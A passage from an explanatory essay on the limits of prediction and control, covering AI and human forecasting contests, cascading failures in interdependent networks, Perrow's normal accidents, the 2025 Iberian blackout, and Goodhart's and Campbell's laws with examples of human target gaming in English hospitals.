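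The rest of the gap could come from missing information or from other kinds of chance, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. The simulated ceiling is also uncertain, because doctors may one day predict some of what the simulation treats as luck. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) uses two hypothetical outcomes to illustrate the difficulty. Better measurement greatly improves predictions of the first, in which chance plays a small part, but helps less with the second, in which chance matters more. A forecaster with a low score today may not know which kind of outcome they are predicting.

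### World events

Wars, elections and company results depend on many people, and forecasting contests give the best record of how well anyone predicts them. In 2026, AI systems matched the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Typical questions in the series ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a given date.

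On a scale where 0 means a tie, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar conclusion from its own test in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best people.

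These results rank forecasters against one another. As Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A tie between people and machines could mean that both are near the limit of what anyone could know, or that the machines happened to be passing the human level in 2026 as they improved. Wilson found that four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system, which suggests the machines have at least a little room to improve.

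Questions in forecasting contests mostly concern the next few weeks or months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the first large studies of political forecasting, wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his early work fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. The rate of decline depends on the question. In a later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

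### Which forecasts does control need?

Even within a single system, some kinds of forecast can be much harder than others. We can forecast one path ("A hurricane will hit Tampa on Thursday"), an average ("Florida will have several hurricanes in the next ten years"), or the effect of an action ("A higher sea wall will reduce flood damage").

Suppose an animal population, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changes at each step by the rule x' = 4x(1 − x). No realistic measurement of the population today would be precise enough to predict its size at step 1,000. But from almost any starting point, the population is below 0.1 about 20% of the time, and that forecast is as accurate for step 1,000 as for step 30. Hayek called this kind of forecast a pattern prediction. Now suppose a gamekeeper reduces the animals' fertility, so that the 4 in the rule becomes 2.8. The population then settles at about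 0.64, whatever its size when the gamekeeper began. In this case, the effect of the action is easier to predict than what would have happened without it. But the gamekeeper has to know the rule to predict that effect, because records of the swings under the old fertility would not by themselves show that the swings would stop.

A controller always has to forecast the effects of possible actions in order to choose between them. Even a good forecast of the course a system will take is not enough for this. Dutch people's stated intentions about having children predict births better than anything else in the survey, but a government cannot learn from this how many births a larger child allowance would bring about.

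When an action treats many people alike, knowing its average effect is often enough, and experimenters can measure that effect without predicting what will happen to any one person. In the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, doctors randomly gave about 200,000 American children the vaccine and about as many a placebo. Nobody could have said which children the vaccine would save, but polio struck 28 per 100,000 in the vaccinated group and 71 per 100,000 in the placebo group.

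Path forecasts become necessary when an action has to reach the right place or person, as when officials must decide which town to evacuate. A city whose model predicts eviction with an R² of 0.05 cannot pick out the families who will lose their homes, so a scheme that helps only the families the model selects will miss many of them. The city can still offer rent support to every poor household in some districts and compare eviction rates there with those in other districts. Lundberg and colleagues similarly advise decision-makers to worry less about a model's accuracy and more about whether decisions based on it improve people's lives.

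The longer a controller must wait to see the result of an action and act again, the further ahead it must forecast. A thermostat needs to look only a few minutes ahead. An evacuation takes a few days, which is within the range of modern weather forecasts. The Bank of England, if the usual estimate is right, has to look 18 to 24 months ahead, much further than most of the questions on which AI systems now match professional forecasters. Frequent correction can compensate even for the unpredictability of a chaotic system, and engineers have held some chaotic systems steady with small, well-timed pushes. Correction works less well when one failure sets off the next faster than anyone can respond.

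Mastery would require far more than this, because the controller would have to know how each action affects particular people and places for as long as the effects last. In a chaotic system, an action changes the path just as a measurement error changes the predicted path, so the action's detailed effects become unpredictable just as quickly. A city that wanted better grades on average could start by testing a tutoring scheme, but to guarantee good grades for one particular child, it would have to foresee events like the death of Bella's father.

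## How do failures spread, and can they be prevented?

A cascade, in which one failure triggers the next, can do its damage before anyone has time to intervene. Engineers and sociologists have argued since the early 1980s about whether good design and management can prevent such disasters, or whether some systems are bound to have them.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this dependence, using two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Links join the nodes within each network at random, and each node in A also has one partner in B. A node works only if its partner works and it can still reach the main body of its own network, just as a power station needs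 both its computer and a connection to the rest of the grid.

A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some nodes in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. These failures cut other nodes off from the main body of A. They stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. The new gaps cut more nodes off from the main body of B, and their partners in A stop working.
4. The process returns to A and continues until a round brings no new failures or nothing is left.

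Suppose each node has four links on average. If 35% of the nodes fail at the start, the cascade dies out and 46% are still working at the end. If 40% fail, the model gives this result:

| Round | Nodes still working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 14 | 11% |
| 15 | 0% |

Around round 8 the losses are down to about 1.5 percentage points a round, and an operator might well think the worst was over.

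The mathematics shows why there is no halfway outcome. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, a the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For a single network,

P = p(1 − e^(−aP)).

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the part of the network that still works. With two networks, a node needs such a link in both, so the term is squared:

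P = p(1 − e^(−aP))².

When P is small, the term in brackets is roughly aP. In a single network the right-hand side is then about paP, so even a tiny working core can sustain itself if pa is greater than 1. As more nodes fail, the core shrinks smoothly and disappears when p reaches 1/a. With two networks the right-hand side is about pa²P², which is much smaller than P, so a small core can't sustain itself and any core that survives must be large. If 1% of the nodes were working in the example above, only about 0.1% would have the links they need in both networks, and the core would keep shrinking until nothing was left.

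Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that two interdependent networks with an average of a links per node collapse when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls to about 2.46/a. Just before the collapse, a share of about 1.26/a is still working. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before its main connected part disappears, while the pair can lose only 39%. At that point, the pair's working share drops from 31% to zero.

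A single network with a few highly connected hubs copes well with random failures, because they rarely strike a hub. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub can have a poorly connected partner that is easy to cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the more unequally the links were distributed in their model, the more fragile the pair became.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that every node depends completely on one partner, that nobody intervenes, and that the connections between the two networks transmit only failures.

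### When connections help

A connection between a power grid and a communications network can also let a control room detect and relieve an overloaded line. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated this on the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They also made failures spread more realistically. When a power line fails, the electricity immediately takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away rather than a nearby one.

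The team knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes that had a communications link, from none to all. They tried three versions:

- Communications equipment has reliable batteries and keeps working in a power cut.
- Communications equipment may fail when its local area loses power. An area that loses half its supply has a 50% chance of losing communications.
- Generators and customers lose their connection to the grid as soon as their local communications fail.

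More coupling made the grid sturdier in the first two versions and more fragile in the third. The team considered the third version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid the situation it describes. When they ran the model by Buldyrev and colleagues on the same networks, more coupling always made the networks more fragile.

A battery lets the control room keep the benefit of a communications link after the power fails, and removes most of the danger of coupling, so asking whether coupling is dangerous in general is not very informative. But in the simulation, the grid on its own was much more vulnerable than a simple model of contagion suggested, though it declined gradually instead of collapsing at a threshold.

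Korkali and colleagues also made assumptions that favour control. In their model, the control room works out the best response and carries it out before the cascade can go further. They also used a linearised model of power flows. Such models normally treat voltage as constant, so theirs could not have reproduced the rise in voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

### Normal accidents

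In these simulations, the researchers know how everything is connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents that the people in charge could not understand as they happened. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, he developed a theory that some systems will have such accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow explains that two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make a system prone to failures that spread. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails, the reason is usually clear. A nuclear plant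 is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways that confuse the operators and spread before they understand what is happening.

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a fault in the plant's water-purifying equipment stopped the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but workers had left two valves on the pumps' pipes closed after a test. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it was supposed to, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

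Emergency pumps then began to force water into the reactor. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level in the core. They could see the level rising in a connected tank, the pressuriser, and had been trained not to let it fill up, so they cut back the emergency flow. Two hours into the accident, somebody who had just arrived realised what was wrong, but more than half of the core melted.

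According to Perrow, there were four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. He concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

But Perrow's own evidence makes the accident look more preventable than he thought. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced a similar leak and also cut back the emergency flow. That reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then proposed warning every plant with the same equipment. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow describes how the proposal went to the customer service department and stayed there for months. When an engineer finally ran into the manager concerned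 and asked about it, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting.

Perrow answered that this warning stood out only in hindsight. American plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a good way to sort them. The right advice was not obvious either. After the accident the company told operators to keep the emergency water flowing, but this proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the company largely reversed its advice.

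He also argued that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. So many alarms sounded at Three Mile Island that operators had to turn some off. They did not use one backup cooling system because they thought it would leak radioactive material. In 1966, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system, and it may encourage people to take more risks.

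The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, someone who can see the whole system needs to make decisions quickly, which favours central control. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are most likely to notice something odd and need the freedom to act on it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could manage both ways at once.

Perrow's theory is weak because it calls accidents "inevitable" without saying how often they will happen. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, then 400 reactors running for 50 years have an 86% chance of at least one. If the yearly chance is 1 in a million, that falls to 2%. Given enough time, an accident becomes almost certain in both cases, but most people would regard the second kind of reactor as far safer. Perrow did once give a figure, in 1981, when he expected about sixteen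 more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. "Near accident" is too vague for anyone to score this forecast, but no American power reactor has had a meltdown since.

Perrow also conceded that the best-known disasters of the 1980s were not system accidents in his sense. He blamed the chemical leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill on large, avoidable mistakes. A single system accident could be unacceptable, so his case for abandoning some technologies does not depend on such accidents being common, but it still requires some estimate of how likely one is.

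### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. An officer compared the job to running San Francisco Airport with one short runway that rocks from side to side, live bombs lying about and a crew of 20-year-olds.

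The crew turned over almost completely about every forty months. The researchers thought this helped in some ways, even though it ought to have made the work more dangerous. Everyone was constantly training somebody or learning a new job, and newcomers questioned habits that a settled crew would have stopped noticing. The researchers also saw the Navy combining two management styles that Perrow thought incompatible. The ship had a strict chain of command on paper, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt everything if he saw a danger. Superiors did not punish him if he was wrong, and often congratulated him in public if he was right.

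The safety record has improved. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these figures cover all naval aircraft, and the Navy had a much larger fleet in 1954. It also introduced angled flight decks and better landing aids, so the way crews organised their work cannot explain the whole fall.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. They argue that the Berkeley researchers had chosen systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. The crews also had almost complete technical knowledge of their work, whereas two decades after identifying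 the problem, NASA's engineers still could not fully explain why foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank. Safety is also easier to put first when the main purpose of an exercise is to launch and land aircraft safely than in a war or when a company's survival depends on a deadline.

If this criticism lets researchers relabel any system with a good record as loosely coupled, no record could count against Perrow's theory. To avoid this, they need to measure coupling before they look at the accidents. Perrow cites Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker's attempt to do this at petrochemical plants, which supported his theory.

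### Designing for safety

Dulac and colleagues also argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding backups and extra protective devices). They rank it among the most expensive and least effective remedies. Engineers can often replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, add slack, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong ones. They can do this without predicting every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways a ship might sink.

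This is unfair to Perrow's later position. In *Accidents, Normal* he recommends simplifying and decoupling dangerous systems, and notes that most industries have gradually done so. The remaining disagreement is largely about what is lost by simplifying. Perrow reports that Canadian reactors are said to be more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient, and he doubted that companies would give up the efficiency. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and that where they can't, society has to decide how much risk to accept.

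Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts using her method start with the harm they want to avoid and work out the conditions that would prevent it. They then trace who or what enforces each condition, and with what information. At Three Mile Island, the condition was that water must cover the core. The operators were responsible for keeping it covered, but they had no direct reading of the water level, and the light for the valve was misleading.

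Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability, because an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA probably lost the *Mars Polar Lander* this way in 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded, the jolt produced a signal that the software registered as a landing, so the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Extra copies of the same sensor or software would not have prevented this.

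### Nuclear weapons and airliners

The political scientist Scott Sagan went through American nuclear weapons records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many more close calls than outsiders had known about. Nuclear weapons ought to be a favourable case for the high-reliability school, because the military takes their safety very seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

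Sagan compared the two theories with such incidents and judged Perrow's the better guide. According to Perrow's summary of Sagan's findings, training was often ineffective, and units failed to learn from accidents because they had their own interests to protect. Sagan later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

Somebody stopped the planes, and no nuclear war has started by accident. But this record is weak evidence that the controls are safe enough, given how catastrophic a single failure would be. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

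Commercial aviation provides far better evidence, because there are tens of millions of flights a year. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one in every 350,000 passengers who boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977 died in an accident or attack. By 2018–2022 the risk had fallen by a factor of about 39, to one in 13.7 million. No commercial passenger jet had a fatal crash anywhere in the world in 2017, although Perrow had written around 2001 that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month.

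Perrow acknowledged the falling accident rate, and some of the reasons fit his theory. Jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced, and separation rules loosened the coupling between aircraft. But airlines also added safeguards, including a device that warns pilots of an impending collision and instructs them to climb or descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the device instructed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo plane whose pilots were following the device. All 71 people on both aircraft died. Perrow described this kind of interaction, but pilots can now avoid repeating it by following a simple rule: the device takes priority over the controller. Flying has become far safer overall, even with the added safeguards.

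Investigators can study each plane crash, and regulators can then require changes to thousands of similar aircraft. The people in charge of nuclear weapons cannot get this much feedback, and would not want the accidents it would require.

### The Iberian blackout

Power grids fall between the two. They run continuously, so engineers have plenty of experience of normal operation, but a complete collapse is rare. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed together, in the worst European blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026.

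The problem was excess voltage, not a shortage of electricity. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down. If the voltage at a generator gets too high, a protective relay disconnects the generator to prevent damage.

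The main events, from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Digital Substation, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power on the grid oscillates twice. Operators stop this by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
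| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |
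| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The blackout came 32 seconds after the transformer disconnected. Spain's mainland grid lost all 25,638 MW of the demand it was supplying, and Portugal's lost all 5,900 MW. Portugal's grid was fully restored after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

Each generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Several weaknesses made this possible. Spanish rules required most renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when they cut production. Several large conventional generators absorbed less than the rules required. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the voltage at which some generators could disconnect, while the limit elsewhere in Europe was 420. Other generators had relays set to disconnect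 even earlier than the rules allowed. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could not monitor, also switched off. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The blackout revived a dispute about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The panel described a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Maturana and Blackburn, 2026) and did not blame wind or solar power as such. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning generators, which help a grid resist sudden changes in frequency, would not by themselves have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

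Perrow's supporters can find much in this blackout to support their view. No single weakness would have caused it. By the usual planning test, the grid could have survived the loss of any one component that morning, but several problems interacted. The measures that calmed the oscillations raised the voltage. Relays that protected individual generators helped bring down the whole grid. The automatic defences cut off customers as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of power, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage.

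However, Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable rules. Better enforcement alone might have slowed or stopped the cascade. It was therefore not a pure example of a normal accident, because in Perrow's purest cases nobody does anything seriously wrong.

The panel wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even harmless ones, and to hold joint emergency drills. The high-reliability school has always favoured remedies of this kind, but even the best-trained crew could not have diagnosed and stopped this cascade in half a minute.

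Leveson's approach fits the evidence best. Many plants had no instructions to respond to voltage, operators could not see what rooftop panels were doing, and safety margins were tiny. The panel recommends correcting each of these problems and automating the shunt reactors. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the solutions as "already technologically deployable". In June 2025, well before the panel finished, Spain's regulator approved rules that let renewable plants help control voltage. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, and automatic switching adds another part that can go wrong.

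The recovery also supports the simulations by Korkali and colleagues. The main grid operators' communications kept working during the blackout, but voice systems failed at generators and local distribution companies, which slowed the restart. The panel therefore recommends at least 24 hours of backup for communications.

The rest of Europe kept its power. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* explains that protective devices stopped the loss of synchronism from spreading further into the continent. France could disconnect from Spain in a fraction of a second because engineers had prepared for grids falling out of step.

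The blackout is good evidence that nobody can guarantee a power supply, but it does little to show that attempts to control a grid usually fail. Sixteen hours without power in 20 years is about 0.01% of the time. The panel's remedies could reduce that figure if they prevent another cascade of this kind, but they will do less to prevent one that nobody has thought of. Europe's emergency defences in 2025 were designed mainly for falling frequency, and the voltage rose too fast even for the official scale that classifies grid incidents. The high voltage in Spain lasted 16 seconds, and *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026) records that high voltage counts as a violation on that scale only if it lasts more than 30.

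## Why do measures fail once they are used for control?

The European scale for grid incidents missed the high voltage in Spain because of how its designers defined a violation. An indicator can also work well for years and then stop working because someone starts to rely on it. This happened to British officials with the money supply in the early 1970s, and it led Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, to make the remark now known as Goodhart's law.

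### What happened to British money

In 1970 Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett published estimates of how the amount of money people wanted to hold depended on their incomes, prices and interest rates. If this relationship was stable, the Bank of England could slow money growth by raising interest rates and use it as a guide to spending. Another Bank economist concluded in 1972 that equations for this relationship were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

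The data came from a period when the authorities set ceilings on bank lending and the big banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. In 1971 both the ceilings and the cartel ended, and the authorities planned to rely more on interest rates.

In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche tested equations estimated before the reform against data from the next ten quarters. For M1, roughly cash and current accounts, the errors were significant in only two quarters. For M3, which also includes deposits that earn interest, the equation underpredicted growth in nine quarters, by more than twice the standard error in eight of them. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

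The banks had begun to compete for large deposits by offering higher rates, while keeping their lending rates low to attract borrowers. Sometimes the deposit rate was higher than the lending rate. A company could then borrow £1 million at 10%, deposit it at 11% and make £10,000 a year. This "merry-go-round" added £1 million to M3 without anyone buying anything. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the Bank made matters worse with one of its main controls, a call for "special deposits" from the banks to leave them short of funds. This narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates further and encouraged more of the same borrowing.

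A little algebra shows why the old data gave no warning. Suppose the demand for money is really

m = k + ay − br − cs,

where y is income, r is the interest rate on other assets and s is the spread between the banks' lending and deposit rates. Under the cartel the spread stayed at a fixed value s₀, so a statistician would have estimated

m = (k − cs₀) + ay − br.

The constant includes the effect of the spread, so no amount of data from those years would reveal c. When the spread falls from s₀ to s₁, people hold c(s₀ − s₁) more money than the equation predicts.

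Someone who knew how banks worked could still predict some of the trouble. In February 1971 Goodhart advised his colleagues to watch M1, because M3 would be misleading after the reform. The Bank toned down this advice in the paper it sent to the Treasury. But Goodhart admits that he and his colleagues did not foresee how far competition would narrow the spread.

Inflation later peaked at over 25%, so anyone who had taken the growth of M3 as a warning of inflation would still have been right, though perhaps partly by luck. Goodhart thinks that much of M3's growth was artificial but that easy money did feed the boom. He leaves open how much of the inflation came from monetary policy and how much from oil prices and wage indexation.

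Other countries had similar trouble. In an account reprinted in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that central banks tended to target whichever measure of money had tracked incomes most closely, and that this link seemed to break down most for the measures they chose. Some of this could be chance, since the strongest of several past correlations is usually partly due to luck. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked about a law of his own, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on only limited observation.

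### How the wording changed

Two decades later, Keith Hoskin (1996), writing about accountability, restated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, or 2.1. The more people expect students to get one, the less it helps to distinguish between them.

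Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two things. The M3 figures stayed accurate, but they stopped being a reliable guide to incomes and spending. In Strathern's version, the measure itself becomes less informative. If 90% of students get a 2.1 or better, an employer learns little from the degree, even if every mark is honest and the teaching has improved. Strathern's version also drops the words "tend to", which turns a joke about a tendency into a rule without exceptions. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four versions in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and suggest that people now use the term so widely that its meaning may be ambiguous.

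### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason to expect breakdowns like the one in Britain. People decide what to do partly by guessing what the government will do, so a relationship economists estimate under one policy reflects those guesses.

Suppose that when households get a tax cut, they spend a tenth of everything they expect to gain from it in the first year. Past tax cuts have faded gradually, so a cut of £1 this year has meant a further ρ pounds next year, ρ² the year after, and so on. Ignoring interest, the cut is worth 1/(1 − ρ) pounds altogether, and for each pound of this year's cut households spend

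β = 0.1/(1 − ρ)

in the first year. If ρ is 0.8, the cut is worth £5 and β is 0.5. Economists who study the record will find that households spend 50p of every pound.

Now a government facing a recession relies on this estimate and announces a one-year rebate. This makes ρ zero, so households spend 10p of each pound and the policy has a fifth of the effect the government expected. The coefficient has fallen, although households are following the same rule as before.

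An economist who knew the rule could have predicted this. For this reason Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Lucas less pessimistic than Goodhart. On Lucas's view, economists can model how people make decisions and then work out how they will react to a new policy. But it is hard to find behaviour that stays the same. A recession, for example, might frighten households into saving more, and then the figure of a tenth would change too.

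Goodhart considers his law somewhat broader, because it also covers the authorities' behaviour. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may do nothing when they notice someone manipulating the figures.

### Campbell's law

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

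He took examples from many fields:

- American police departments came under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.
- In Texarkana, schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.
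- Soviet nail factories with a target for weight made the largest nails, and those with a target for number made the smallest.
- In Vietnam, the US military began to count only bodies left on the battlefield, because earlier estimates of enemy deaths were unbelievably high. It then used the count to judge its own units. Campbell linked the massacre of civilians at My Lai to the pressure to produce bodies.

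Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He had collected failures, so his cases cannot show how often indicators become corrupt. But he also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. Officials guarded the vote counts with elaborate precautions and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently.

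He also noticed that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune, even though governments and employers used it, and he urged researchers to find out why. A likely reason is that the statisticians who collect the prices gain nothing from a higher or lower figure. This protection failed in Argentina, where the government began interfering with its statistics agency in 2007. The agency then reported inflation of around 10% when private estimates were more than twice as high.

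### Three ways to lose an indicator

Goodhart's and Campbell's examples involve at least three different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

People may adapt their behaviour to the measure. The companies on the merry-go-round really did borrow and deposit the money, and the Soviet factories really did make the nails, so an auditor would have found their records in order. To discover the problem, the controller needs other evidence about the goal, such as complaints from carpenters who can't get medium-sized nails.

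People may falsify the record, as the burglar did with his extra confessions. An audit does help against this, provided that the auditor has no stake in the result. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator uncovered the coaching.

The controller may also break the link between an indicator and what made it informative. Steele imagines a government that notices that births rise about a year after wedding ring sales do, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and they have as many children as before. Ring sales now reflect the restriction instead of couples' plans. An audit would find nothing wrong because nobody has cheated. To avoid the mistake, the government would have had to ask why ring sales and births rose together.

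This last mechanism can also operate when control succeeds. If a thermostat turns up the heating whenever the weather gets colder and keeps an office at exactly 20°C, the records will show no correlation between the heating and the office temperature. An observer might conclude that the heating does nothing. So the collapse of a statistical regularity does not by itself show that control has failed.

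### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 the British government gave health service organisations in England up to three stars, based largely on whether they met a few key targets. It published the results, and managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning.

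The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. England is therefore unlikely to have simply benefited from a UK-wide trend, though the comparison relies on figures that the hospitals themselves supplied.

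Bevan and Hood also found plenty of gaming. Inspectors reported that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others turned trolleys into "beds" by putting them in hallways. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

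Patient surveys give a rough check on the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said so. Two years earlier the survey figure had been 69%. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but their answers suggest that waits did get shorter, though by less than the hospitals claimed. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

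Later studies of the four-hour target were more favourable. In 2009 Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for signs that hospitals had met the target by neglecting other care or manipulating the figures. They found large reductions in waiting times and no evidence of either problem.

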